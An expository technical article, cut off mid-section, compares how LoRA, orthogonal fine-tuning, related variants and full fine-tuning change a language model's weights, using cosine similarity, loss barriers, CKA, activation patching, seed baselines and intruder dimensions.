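# Do LoRA, orthogonal and full fine-tuning learn the same behavior through the same internal change?

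## What fine-tuning changes and what counts as the same change

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network that has already learned from a large, general dataset. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing. A developer then fine-tunes it on a smaller set of examples so that it, say, solves mathematics problems step by step or declines certain requests. The developer can let training change every number in the model, which is called full fine-tuning, or restrict it to a small family of changes, which takes less computation. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is among the most widely used of the restricted methods. These methods often reach about the same test scores as full fine-tuning, but similar scores don't establish that they make the same change inside the model. This matters to people who inspect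 fine-tuned models for hidden defects, because a detection method that works on one kind of fine-tuning may fail on another.

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. For each token (a word or part of a word), a transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream, usually a few thousand numbers long. Each layer computes an update from the residual stream and adds it back. Within a layer, attention heads move information from one token to another, and a second block, the MLP, processes each token separately. Nearly all of this computation uses weight matrices. A weight matrix W is a table of numbers that turns an input vector x into an output vector Wx.

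Fine-tuning changes these tables. If W₀ is a pretrained matrix and W the same matrix after fine-tuning, the weight update is ΔW = W − W₀. The methods differ in their parameterization, the rule that says which numbers training may change and how those numbers combine with W₀. (It is also possible to leave the weights alone and add a fixed vector, a steering vector, to the residual stream.)

### Taking a matrix apart

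The parameterizations, and many of the tools for comparing them, rest on the singular value decomposition. Any matrix M factors as

M = UΣVᵀ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The vectors v₁, v₂, … are perpendicular directions in the input space, and u₁, u₂, … are perpendicular directions in the output space. The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are non-negative. M scales the part of an input that lies along v₁ by σ₁ and maps it onto u₁, then does the same for each remaining direction and adds up the results. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) stretches inputs horizontally by a factor of 3 and leaves the vertical direction unchanged, so its singular values are 3 and 1.

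The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. The output of a rank-1 matrix depends only on the input's component along one direction, so inputs perpendicular to that direction map to zero. An orthogonal matrix has full rank, and all its singular values equal 1, so it rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them.

### Full fine-tuning, LoRA and the reason to expect agreement

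Full fine-tuning puts no restriction on the update. It trains all mn entries of a matrix with m rows and n columns:

W = W₀ + ΔW

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix contains about 16.8 million numbers. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta studied how many numbers fine-tuning has to train in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020). They put all the weights of a model into one long vector θ, fixed a random projection P from a small space into the full one, and trained only a short vector z, so that θ = θ₀ + P(z). They then looked for the shortest z that still reached 90% of the score of ordinary fine-tuning. RoBERTa-Large, a text-understanding model with 355 million weights, needed about 200 numbers to judge whether two sentences paraphrase each other, and about 800 on a much larger set of question pairs. The count fell as pretraining went on, and it tended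 to be lower in larger models.

This is the intrinsic-dimension hypothesis: near the pretrained weights, good solutions to a new task already exist within a space of very few dimensions. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, carried the idea over to single matrices and supposed that the update to each one has a low "intrinsic rank". LoRA builds the supposition in. It freezes W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B with m rows and r columns and A with r rows and n columns:

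W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

The constant α scales the update. B starts at zero and A at random Gaussian values, so their product is zero and training begins exactly at the pretrained model. The developer chooses the rank r. With r = 16, the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needs 131,072 trained numbers, under 1% of the full count. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough where the full rank was 12,288. LoRA cannot express an update of rank above r. If an input is perpendicular to all r rows of A, the layer gives the same output as it did before fine-tuning.

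Aghajanyan and colleagues' result gives weaker grounds than it seems to for expecting LoRA and full fine-tuning to agree. The argument is that if full fine-tuning only ever makes a low-rank change, a method confined to low-rank changes gives up nothing and should arrive at roughly the same place. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024), which compares the two methods by their singular vectors, cites the hypothesis as a reason to expect this. But unrestricted training may not find the solution that exists in a small space. Low dimension is also not the same as low rank. Aghajanyan and colleagues' random projection spreads its 200 numbers over every weight in the model, and the resulting ΔW would ordinarily have full rank. Their threshold was also only 90% of the full score, so a model with 76.5% accuracy counts as matching one with 85%.

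There is a mechanical reason, too, for the two methods to part ways from the first step. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to W, the table of slopes that training follows downhill. Plain gradient descent moves a fully fine-tuned matrix along −G. He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, work out the corresponding step for LoRA. Apart from constants and a negligible term, it runs along

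−(BBᵀG + GAᵀA)

At the start B is zero, so only GAᵀA remains. Multiplying by AᵀA discards every part of the gradient's rows that lies outside the r random directions in A. Two LoRA runs with different random seeds therefore take different first steps on the same batch, and both differ from the first step of full fine-tuning. Whether these differences persist to the end of training is an empirical question.

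LoRA updates should be compared by their product BA, because many different pairs of factors give the same product. Take r = 1, with B the column (1, 2) and A the row (3, 4). Their product has rows (3, 4) and (6, 8). The column (10, 20) and the row (0.3, 0.4) give the same product. More generally, replacing B with Bg⁻¹ and A with gA leaves BA unchanged for any invertible r by r matrix g. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this symmetry to analyze how LoRA trains. At r = 16, g has 256 entries, so the factors have 256 degrees of freedom that don't affect the update. Comparing the B of one model with the B of another can thus make identical updates look unrelated. Averaging the factors is worse, because it can remove the new behavior entirely. The pairs (B, A) and (−B, −A) define the same model, but both factors average to zero, which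 gives back the pretrained model.

### Other starting points and separate lengths

PiSSA and MiLoRA keep LoRA's two thin matrices and change where they begin. Both subtract a starting product B₀A₀ from the frozen matrix so that the model as a whole is unchanged at the outset:

W = (W₀ − B₀A₀) + BA

*PiSSA* (Meng, Wang and Zhang, 2024) fills B₀A₀ with the r largest components of the singular value decomposition of W₀. The matrix acts most strongly in these directions, so Meng and colleagues expect training them to fit new data faster. *MiLoRA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the r smallest components instead, on the view that these hold noise or rarely used information and that changing them disturbs less of what the model has already learned. These choices set only the starting values. In MiLoRA, B and A can still move into the large components during training, and Wang and colleagues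 say they preferred this to a strict constraint.

For both methods, ΔW = BA − B₀A₀, a difference of two matrices of rank r, so its rank can reach 2r. The *Atlas* (Li et al.) proves that the rank of LoRA's ΔW cannot exceed 2r, whatever the starting values of B and A, as long as training begins exactly at the pretrained model.

DoRA separates the length of each column of the matrix from its direction. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DoRA*, define it as

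W = m · (W₀ + BA) / ‖W₀ + BA‖

where the division brings every column to length 1 and the trained vector m then gives each column a new length. (Implementations differ on whether the lengths belong to columns or to rows.) Because m can stretch all columns at once, DoRA's ΔW may have full rank. Doubling the whole matrix is a simple example: ΔW is then W₀ itself, which LoRA at a small rank cannot produce, while DoRA has only to double m.

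The design came out of an early attempt to compare how LoRA and full fine-tuning change a model's weights. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned VL-BART, a model for images and text, both ways on four image–text tasks. At four points in training, they measured how much the columns of the attention matrices had changed in length and direction on average. The two changes were positively correlated under LoRA but mildly negatively correlated under full fine-tuning, where matrices whose columns turned more tended to change less in length. Liu and colleagues interpreted this as a limit on what LoRA can learn. Shuttleworth and colleagues point out that the pattern might equally arise because the LoRA model had fitted the task less well, and the comparison cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

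### Rotating instead of adding

Orthogonal fine-tuning, or OFT, multiplies where LoRA adds:

W = W₀R, with RᵀR = I

Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling Text-to-Image Diffusion by Orthogonal Finetuning*, devised orthogonal fine-tuning for image generators. Each output neuron of a layer has a row of weights, and they supposed that a network's knowledge sits largely in the angles between these rows. Applying the same rotation R to all rows preserves these angles. R starts as the identity matrix I. To keep R orthogonal throughout training, they computed it from a matrix Q that satisfies Qᵀ = −Q, using the Cayley formula R = (I + Q)(I − Q)⁻¹, which yields rotations but no reflections. To save parameters, they also built R from small blocks along the diagonal, so that each block mixes only its own group of input coordinates.

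In terms of the singular value decomposition W₀ = UΣVᵀ, OFT produces W₀R = UΣ(VᵀR), which leaves the singular values σᵢ and output directions uᵢ unchanged and rotates only the input directions vᵢ. OFT can therefore change which inputs produce a given response, but it cannot make the response stronger or create an output direction that the pretrained matrix lacked. Any measure of change based on the singular values or the uᵢ would be zero after exact OFT, however much the model had learned. Software often only approximates the inverse in the Cayley formula, so the *Atlas* of Li and colleagues excludes one popular library's default OFT from its exact results.

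One method belongs to both families. A Householder reflection I − 2uuᵀ, with u a vector of length 1, flips the part of an input that lies along u and leaves the rest alone. Householder reflection adaptation, or HRA, multiplies W₀ by a chain of r of them:

W = W₀(I − 2u₁u₁ᵀ)(I − 2u₂u₂ᵀ) … (I − 2uᵣuᵣᵀ)

The product of HRA's reflections is orthogonal, so HRA keeps every singular value of W₀, as OFT does. *Bridging The Gap between Low-rank and Orthogonal Adaptation via Householder Reflection Adaptation* (Yuan, Liu and Xu, 2024) also shows that this product equals I + CΓCᵀ, where C has the r reflection vectors as its columns and Γ is a small triangular matrix. The weight change is then ΔW = W₀CΓCᵀ, which has rank at most r, as in LoRA. An update can therefore satisfy the low-rank and orthogonal constraints together, and a difference between a LoRA model and an OFT model need not come from the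 rotation itself.

| Method | Fine-tuned matrix | Start | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | W₀ + ΔW | ΔW = 0 | Nothing |
| LoRA | W₀ + (α/r)BA | B = 0, A random | Updates of rank above r |
| PiSSA | (W₀ − B₀A₀) + BA | BA = r largest singular components | Updates of rank above 2r |
| MiLoRA | (W₀ − B₀A₀) + BA | BA = r smallest singular components | Updates of rank above 2r |
| DoRA | W₀ + BA with a trained length for each column | B = 0, original lengths | Matrices that no rescaling of columns brings within rank r of W₀ |
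| OFT | W₀R, R a rotation | R = I | Any new singular value |
| HRA | W₀ times r reflections | Equal reflections in pairs, which cancel (a common default) | Any new singular value; updates of rank above r |

These constraints guarantee some differences in how the methods change a model, but the resulting scores can still be nearly equal. When Yuan and colleagues trained the 7-billion-weight model LLaMA2-7B on mathematics, it correctly answered 50.2% of the GSM8K school math problems after LoRA and 50.1% after OFT, up from 14.6% before this training.

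### Four senses of "the same change"

Two models that behave alike might have undergone the same internal change in at least four senses, and each has its own measure.

The strictest is the same weight update. The usual measure is the cosine between the two updates:

cos(ΔW₁, ΔW₂) = ⟨ΔW₁, ΔW₂⟩ / (‖ΔW₁‖ · ‖ΔW₂‖)

Here ⟨ΔW₁, ΔW₂⟩ is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two matrices, and ‖ΔW‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The measure ignores size, so an update and ten times that update score 1. Two random updates to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix typically have a cosine of about 1/4,096 in absolute value, so 0.2 is a strong resemblance by comparison. Comparing raw weights this way fails for networks that start from separate random weights, because reordering a network's neurons changes its weight matrices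 but not its function. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) reorders the neurons of one image classifier to match the other before comparing the two. Models fine-tuned from a single pretrained model start with their neurons in the same order, which removes most of this problem.

A looser sense is the same basin. Picture the loss as a landscape over all possible weights, with trained models lying in valleys. Walk in a straight line from the weights θ₁ of one model to the weights θ₂ of the other and record the highest loss L on the way:

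loss barrier = max L((1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂) − ½(L(θ₁) + L(θ₂)), for λ between 0 and 1

When the barrier is close to zero, the two models are linearly mode connected and share a basin. The term "linear mode connectivity" goes back to *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), which measured the barrier in error instead of loss and compared networks trained from the same starting point with different noise. According to *Model Merging* (2026), that work found that standard vision models become stable early in training, after which different noise still leads them into one linearly connected region. Fine-tuned models share a much longer training history than that, so a low barrier between them would not be very surprising.

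The third sense leaves the weights aside and asks whether the models have the same hidden states. Feed the same inputs to both models, and write the vectors at some layer as the rows of a table X for one model and Y for the other. After subtracting from each column its average, linear centered kernel alignment, or CKA, is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

the form that *System identification of neural systems* (2023) uses. An equivalent form, which *RL's Razor* (2025) writes out, makes the meaning plainer. The table XXᵀ lists how similar the first model's states are for every pair of inputs, YYᵀ lists the same for the second model, and CKA is the cosine between the two lists after centering. The score runs from 0 to 1. As *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) notes, it does not change when one rotates all the states of a model or scales them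 by a common factor. Two fine-tunes of one model can also score high merely because neither changed much, so their similarity to the pretrained model belongs next to their similarity to each other.

What remains is the same causal mechanism: the same components doing the same work. Activation patching tests for it. Run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and store the output of every attention head. Run it again on "The Colosseum is in the city of", but overwrite the output of one head with the stored value. If the model now leans toward "Paris", that head carries information about which landmark the prompt names. A common score is the share of the behavior that the patch restores:

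(patched − unpatched) / (source − unpatched)

with each term standing for, say, the probability of "Paris". To compare two fine-tuned models, one patches each component in turn and asks whether the same ones matter in both. The components and connections that together account for performance on a task form a circuit. Patching gives more direct evidence about causes than any of the other measures, but its results depend on the pair of prompts, and a head can look unimportant because another one takes over when it fails.

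### How the senses come apart

If two fine-tuned models have identical updates in every matrix, they are the same model, so they also agree in every looser sense. Agreement in the looser senses does not imply identical updates, and a layer with two inputs and two outputs is enough to show this.

Let update P have rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), and let update Q have rows (0, 0) and (1, 5). Suppose every input in the data is (1, 0). Both updates add (0, 1) to the output, so the two models give identical answers, even though the cosine between the updates is only 1/√26, about 0.20. Every point on the line from P to Q also adds (0, 1), so the loss barrier is zero. If the inputs vary in length but keep their direction, the outputs still coincide and CKA is 1. The two models therefore share behavior, basin and hidden states on the original data, but on the input (0, 1), which the data never contained,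 P adds nothing and Q adds (0, 5).

Training can produce a pair like P and Q. Suppose the task is to add (0, 1) to the output for the input (1, 0). Under full fine-tuning, the gradient in the matrix's second column is zero at every step because the second input coordinate is always zero, so training arrives at P. In rank-one LoRA, the row A = (a₁, a₂) starts at random. The gradient for a₂ is also always zero, so a₂ keeps its starting value, and B multiplies that value into the update. The result resembles Q, but with a random number that depends on the seed in place of the 5. Inputs to a real layer point in many directions, but some directions are much rarer than others, and the effect of LoRA's random starting values may persist along the rare ones.

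Two models can also have similar hidden states but different mechanisms. If all of a model's hidden states were rotated by 90 degrees, their CKA with the originals would remain 1, but a next layer with unchanged weights would receive quite different input. Or suppose one model writes a vector into the residual stream from its third attention head, and another model writes the same vector from the seventh head of the same layer. The residual stream after that layer is identical in both, but patching the third head disrupts only the first model's behavior.

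### Two controls

A comparison between methods means little unless the models score about equally on what they learned. Otherwise, an internal difference may only reflect that one model learned more. Which method scores higher can even change between studies. In Meng and colleagues' experiments with LLaMA2-7B, PiSSA beat LoRA on GSM8K by 53.1% to 42.3% after one pass over 100,000 training examples. Wang and colleagues trained the same model on the full set of 395,000 examples from the same source, with different settings, and LoRA scored higher, 60.6% to 58.2%. Learning rate, the size of each training step, is a frequent cause of such reversals. In more than 3,000 runs across 22 tasks, He and colleagues found LoRA and its variants far more sensitive to it than to any other setting. Shuttleworth and colleagues did match their RoBERTa models on task accuracy, and they knew of no earlier work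 that had compared the weight structure of LoRA and full fine-tuning under that condition. Models with equal scores can still miss different questions, so it also helps to check whether they agree on each answer.

The other control is a seed baseline, which measures how much two runs of one method on the same data differ when only the random seed changes. The seed determines LoRA's initial A matrix and usually the order of the data. A cosine of 0.3 between a LoRA update and a full fine-tuning update would suggest that the methods differ if two LoRA runs reach 0.9 with each other, but not if they also reach only 0.3. Each of the four measures needs its own baseline, since changing the seed might change the weights a lot and the hidden states very little.

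Few published comparisons would allow such a check. Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, reviewed 64 papers that introduced or tested parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods. Nine documented repeated training runs, and the spread between them, for both the new method and its main baseline. Seven documented a separate learning-rate search for each method, with at least three values compared on held-out data.

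## One LoRA recipe run with different random seeds

Several papers from 2026 make it possible to set a seed baseline for LoRA, and for weight updates that baseline can be close to zero. In *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran one LoRA recipe with 15 seeds. They trained Qwen3-Omni, a model with about 30 billion weights that takes video, sound and text, to predict fMRI recordings of four people watching the sitcom *Friends* and several films. Training changed rank-16 LoRA matrices in the attention layers, along with a linear readout from the model's hidden states to the activity of 1,000 brain regions.

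The 15 runs scored almost the same. The correlation between predicted and recorded activity averaged 0.3261, with a standard deviation of 0.0002 between seeds. But the runs' updates were nearly perpendicular to each other. The cosine between two runs' updates averaged 0.026 over all 105 pairs, and the distance between two updates was 1.396 times their length, close to the √2 expected for perpendicular vectors of equal length. The largest singular value of the updates was 0.6 to 0.8 times that of the frozen matrix, so the updates were not small.

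These runs agree more when measured closer to the output. Ying and colleagues compared each run's change relative to the frozen model, so the pretrained part shared by all runs could not inflate the figures. On real inputs, the changes in a single matrix's output had an average cosine of 0.151 between seeds. Agreement between the changes in the hidden states was 0.355 after one layer, 0.595 after sixteen and 0.860 at layer 32, where the readout takes its input. Under one shared readout, the changes in predicted brain activity correlated at 0.934. The part specific to each seed was about a tenth of a prediction, and its correlation with the recordings was −0.003, so it was noise for this task.

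It is not obvious why agreement rises with depth. Ying and colleagues measured agreement of only 0.43 to 0.54 at layer 8. The simplest explanation, that independent errors average out over the layers, predicts 0.82 to 0.87 by that point. Training corrects all layers against one shared error, so perhaps the layers need to agree across runs only in their combined effect.

### How the seed chooses the input directions

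The low cosine between weight updates has a more definite cause, which lies in LoRA's random starting A. With s for the scale α/r and G again for the gradient with respect to the full matrix, the gradients for the two factors are

for B: sGAᵀ  for A: sBᵀG

*Rethinking Adapter Placement* (2026) derives the gradients of A and B at the start of training. B starts at zero, which makes A's gradient zero, so, as He and colleagues note, A cannot change until B does. One step of plain gradient descent with step size η gives B = −ηsGAᵀ. After that, A also receives a gradient, but it is proportional to B, which is still small.

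Every row of BA is a weighted sum of the r rows of A, whatever values B takes. The set of all such sums is the row space of A. If A barely changes during training, the update depends on its input only along r directions that the seed determined before training.

Two different seeds give nearly unrelated directions. In a layer with n = 4,096 inputs, the squared length of a unit vector is the sum of its squared components along 4,096 perpendicular directions. At rank 16, a random 16-dimensional subspace therefore contains 16/4,096 of that squared length on average, or about 0.4%.

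The same fraction is roughly the cosine to expect between two runs that aim at exactly the same change. Suppose the ideal update is D, and each run achieves only the part of D that fits into its own row space. Let P₁ and P₂ be the projections onto the two row spaces. Each part keeps about r/n of D's squared length, while the inner product of the two parts is only about (r/n)² of it, so

cos(DP₁, DP₂) ≈ (r/n)² / (r/n) = r/n

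For Qwen3-Omni, where most of the adapted matrices take 2,048 inputs, this gives 0.008. The measured 0.026 is about three times as high but still tiny.

The A matrix can stay close to its initial values during training. Ban and Ji (2025), in *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs*, fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B separately on classification and summarization. When both runs started with the same A, their trained A matrices were highly similar. Earlier researchers had taken such similarity as a sign of knowledge common to the tasks. But when the runs started with different A matrices, the trained A matrices had little in common even for the same task, while the B matrices remained more alike. Ban and Ji also compared A near the beginning and at the end of a run and found it largely unchanged.

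*Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* (2024) describes the reverse experiment on RoBERTa, in which A started at zero and B at random. The pattern of similarities also reversed, so the effect comes largely from the starting values and not from the factor's position in the product. In *Come Together, But Not Right Now* (2025), trained adapters from five seeds and four learning rates form tight clusters around their own starting points. This evidence is weaker because it comes from a two-dimensional t-SNE plot, which keeps neighbors together but does not preserve distances. *SEQR* (2025) summarizes theoretical work according to which a LoRA with a frozen random A should perform about as well as one that trains both factors.

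On the output side, however, each column of B after the first step is a weighted sum of the columns of G, so the directions in which the layer's output changes come from the task. If one output direction dominates G, B will point along it under almost any seed.

Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) measured this split in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*. They trained the language model Qwen3-4B on a fixed set of mathematics solutions from a larger model, applying rank-32 LoRA to the attention matrices with two seeds and three learning rates. The cosine between the two seeds' updates was 0.07 at the lowest learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁷, and 0.36 at the highest, 5 × 10⁻⁵. In the largest singular component of each update, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, the output directions u₁ agreed at 0.99 across seeds, but the input directions v₁ agreed at only 0.07, although this agreement also rose with the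 learning rate. The subspaces spanned by the leading eight output directions were also close across seeds, with a median angle of 26° between them, compared with 76° for unrelated runs.

Nikolich and colleagues call the two seeds functionally the same solution because the model halfway between them had a loss only 0.004 higher, which is practically no loss barrier. The loss here is the cross-entropy of the correct final answer to GSM8K problems, which is higher when the model gives that answer a lower probability. The result fits the split between input and output directions. If both updates write along the same u₁ and respond about equally to typical inputs, then so does their average. The result is weak evidence about unusual inputs, to which the two seeds' v₁ directions could respond quite differently.

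### Runs whose updates do overlap

Updates from different seeds are not always nearly perpendicular. In *The Effect of Tissue Detection on False Positives of Diffusion-Based Artifact Detection*, Moutselos and Maglogiannis (2026) trained rank-16 adapters for a model that learns what normal tissue looks like on microscope slides and flags everything else. They compared pairs of updates by dividing the length of their difference by the geometric mean of their lengths. This ratio was 1.08 to 1.10 for different seeds on the same pool of training images, compared with 0.21 to 0.39 for different pools with the same seed.

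Changing the training pool affected the detector's behavior more than changing the seed did, the reverse of the order for weights. When Moutselos and Maglogiannis changed the method that selects tissue for the pool, the share of clean tissue that the detector wrongly flagged fell from 10.3% to 1.6%. Changing the seed on the better pool lowered it only from 1.6% to 1.2%. They concluded that a weight distance between seeds is not a valid noise floor for comparing adapters.

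They also describe the updates from different seeds as nearly orthogonal, but the distances they measured are too small for that. For two updates of equal length, a relative distance d corresponds to a cosine of 1 − d²/2. A distance of 1.1 therefore means a cosine of about 0.4, whereas orthogonal updates would be 1.41 apart. The distances between updates from the same seed correspond to cosines between 0.92 and 0.98.

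Two studies of image classifiers measured the cosine directly. In *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models*, Watanabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2026) trained rank-16 adapters for seven versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on eight classification tasks with three seeds each. Adapters for the same base model and task had an average cosine of 0.424 between seeds. Their accuracy averaged 90.34%, with a standard deviation of 0.02 points across seeds. *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera, 2026) reports controls for the 168 pairs behind the 0.424 average. The average cosine was about 0.0003 for random rank-16 updates of the same size and 0.014 for adapters trained on different tasks with the same base model. Kawamoto and colleagues call the updates from different seeds strongly aligned. A cosine of 0.424 corresponds to a distance of 1.07, close to what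 Moutselos and Maglogiannis found, though they describe their result in opposite terms.

Kawamoto and colleagues also give a reason to expect some overlap. All runs on one base model and one task have the same loss gradient at the pretrained weights. Near the start of training, the change in the loss is approximately the inner product g·τ, where g is this gradient and τ is the whole LoRA update, both written as vectors. If A and B follow gradient descent on this simplified loss in continuous time, g·τ starts at zero and can only fall. It is therefore negative for every run at any later time, so every update has a positive component along −g. If each update is scaled to length 1, the average over all seeds also has a positive component along −g and cannot be zero. The expected cosine between two independent runs is the squared length of this average, so it is positive.

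This argument shows that the average cosine is positive, but not how large it is. It holds for the simplified loss, and Kawamoto and colleagues state that it guarantees neither a positive cosine for every pair nor a positive average after real training. Even with a positive average, the updates could be nearly perpendicular. The frozen-A estimate r/n, for example, is also positive but is only 0.02 for CLIP, whose matrices take 768 inputs.

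Training must have moved the A matrices for the cosine to reach 0.424. If they had stayed at their random starting values, the cosine could not have exceeded that of the smallest angle between their row spaces, whatever B did. For large random subspaces, this limit is about 2√(r/n), or 0.29 for CLIP. It is about 0.22 for Qwen3-4B, whose hidden states have 2,560 entries, so training must also have moved A in Nikolich and colleagues' runs at the highest learning rate.

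| Adapters | Rank | Learning rate | Training | Cosine across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues, brain activity | 16 | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,429 steps | 0.026 |
| Nikolich and colleagues, mathematics | 32 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 steps | 0.07 |
| Nikolich and colleagues, mathematics | 32 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 steps | 0.36 |
| Moutselos and Maglogiannis, tissue slides | 16 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 steps | about 0.4, from the distance |
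| Kawamoto and colleagues, image classes | 16 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 to 76 passes over the data | 0.424 |

Learning rate and training length explain part of the spread. AdamW, the optimizer in the CLIP studies and the usual choice for LoRA, changes each parameter by at most roughly the learning rate per step. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a thousand steps can shift an entry of A by about 0.0005. Common LoRA software initializes these entries between −0.02 and 0.02 for a layer with 2,560 inputs, so A barely changes. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, the possible shift is 0.05, which is larger than the starting values, so the shared gradient can turn A toward the same directions under every seed. The CLIP runs used a lower rate but trained for longer (five passes over MNIST's handwritten digits take more than 4,000 steps), and their narrower layers also give random subspaces more overlap before training.

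The scale of A's starting values matters for the same reason. The smaller they are, the sooner the learned part of A outweighs the random part. Hu and colleagues drew these values from a Gaussian distribution, while common software uses a uniform distribution whose range depends on the width of the layer.

The brain-encoding runs do not fit this account, because they had the highest learning rate but the lowest cosine. At a learning rate of 6 × 10⁻⁴, A could have moved many times its starting size in 1,429 steps, yet Ying and colleagues attribute the near-perpendicular updates to A changing little. Each of their steps used a single stretch of recording, so noisy gradients may have pushed A back and forth, or in directions specific to each run. The readout also changed during training, which may have contributed; the CLIP studies kept their classifiers fixed. These explanations are guesses,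 because the four sets of runs differ in model, task, layer width and batch size, and only Nikolich and colleagues changed the learning rate while holding everything else constant.

### Reading a low cosine between two methods

A low cosine between a LoRA update and a full fine-tuning update is therefore poor evidence that the two methods learned different things. Suppose full fine-tuning produces the update D, and LoRA, with A frozen, comes as close to D as its row space allows. The cosine between the two updates is then about √(r/n), or 0.06 for rank 16 and 4,096 inputs. A cosine is evidence of a difference between methods only if it is clearly below what the random A alone would produce, and at these sizes that value is already close to zero.

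Each method needs its own baseline. Full fine-tuning, PiSSA, MiLoRA and ordinary OFT have no random starting matrix, so their seeds mainly change the order of the data. Two PiSSA runs might well have a higher cosine similarity than two LoRA runs without behaving any more alike.

Using one seed throughout doesn't solve the problem, because sharing a seed itself makes runs agree. At a single seed, Nikolich and colleagues found a cosine of 0.996 between training on all of the solutions and training only on the correct ones. The leading input directions of most of their training objectives also agreed at 0.99 or better. However, one objective run at two seeds agreed on that direction at only 0.07, so much of the match came from the shared A, not from learning the same features of the input. The output directions are better evidence of convergence, since they stayed nearly identical when the seed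 changed.

Even at one seed, distance in weight space does not reliably predict changes in behavior. When Moutselos and Maglogiannis removed images with marker ink from the training pool, the adapters moved by 0.26 on average and the false-alarm rate stayed at about 10%. When they changed the tissue detector, the adapters moved only slightly more, by 0.32, but false alarms fell by more than four fifths.

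A cosine well above its baseline is informative. By comparing an adapter with reference adapters from other runs, Kawamoto and colleagues correctly identified which of seven CLIP models it had been trained on in all 168 cases, even when the references came from other tasks. A low cosine shows that the weights differ, which matters to anyone who merges adapters or builds a detector that inspects weights directly. Adapters with a low cosine may also behave differently on inputs unlike their training data. The 0.934 agreement between the brain-encoding runs does not rule this out, because it was measured on footage similar to their training footage.

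## LoRA and full fine-tuning compared by their singular vectors

Another way to compare LoRA with full fine-tuning is to check whether the whole fine-tuned matrix, W₀ + ΔW, still acts most strongly in the same directions as the pretrained matrix W₀. Shuttleworth and colleagues (2024, revised for NeurIPS 2025) did this and found that LoRA often gives a matrix strong new directions, which they call intruder dimensions, while full fine-tuning almost never does.

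They trained RoBERTa-base, a small text-understanding model, on six classification tasks, once with full fine-tuning and once with LoRA at each of several ranks from 1 to 64. The tasks covered sentiment, duplicate questions, fact checking, entailment and common sense. On the entailment task MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, full fine-tuning reached 87.5% accuracy and the LoRA runs between 86.8% and 87.4%. The widest gap was 3.7 points, on the common-sense test WinoGrande.

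Shuttleworth and colleagues also analyzed versions of LLaMA2-7B that Biderman, Portes and colleagues had fine-tuned on code or mathematics for *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024). The LoRA versions tended to do worse on the new task than the fully fine-tuned ones, so the two methods come close to the same behavior only in the RoBERTa runs.

### Counting intruder dimensions

The count starts from the singular value decompositions of the pretrained and fine-tuned matrices. Take the k output directions of the fine-tuned matrix with the largest singular values, y₁ to yₖ, and compare each one with every output direction xᵢ of the pretrained matrix. The direction yⱼ is an intruder dimension if

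max over i of |cos(yⱼ, xᵢ)| < ε

Adding up the intruders in all matrices gives the count for the model. Shuttleworth and colleagues mostly used k = 10 and tried a range of values for the threshold ε. (Exact OFT would always score zero.)

In RoBERTa, LoRA at ranks up to 16 produced intruders even when ε was low. In LLaMA2-7B, they appeared at ranks up to at least 256, but the rank-2,048 model trained on mathematics had none, and its curve closely resembled full fine-tuning's. Fully fine-tuned models had almost no intruders among their top ten directions, even with ε between 0.6 and 0.9. Full fine-tuning thus adjusts the leading directions slightly, whereas LoRA inserts new ones among them. An intruder develops gradually during training. Its singular value grows, it moves up the ranking, and its direction keeps changing.

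The difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning weakens among lower-ranked singular vectors. When Shuttleworth and colleagues set ε to 0.5 and examined a growing share of each matrix's singular vectors, LoRA usually still had more intruders than full fine-tuning. But the LLaMA2-7B models trained on code had very similar distributions of intruders under the two methods. The researchers suggest that code differs so much from ordinary text that any method has to change the weights a lot.

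They also ran four variants of LoRA on MNLI with default settings: AdaLoRA, which distributes rank unevenly among the matrices; LoRA+, which gives A and B different learning rates; VeRA, which freezes two random factors and trains only vectors that rescale them; and PiSSA. All four produced intruders, and PiSSA produced many, though at rank 64 the variants tended to have very few.

Ordinary LoRA runs with five different seeds had nearly the same number of intruders. Shuttleworth and colleagues did not compare whether those intruders pointed the same way, so this result is compatible with the nearly perpendicular updates that other researchers found across seeds.

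### Why a strong update adds a new direction

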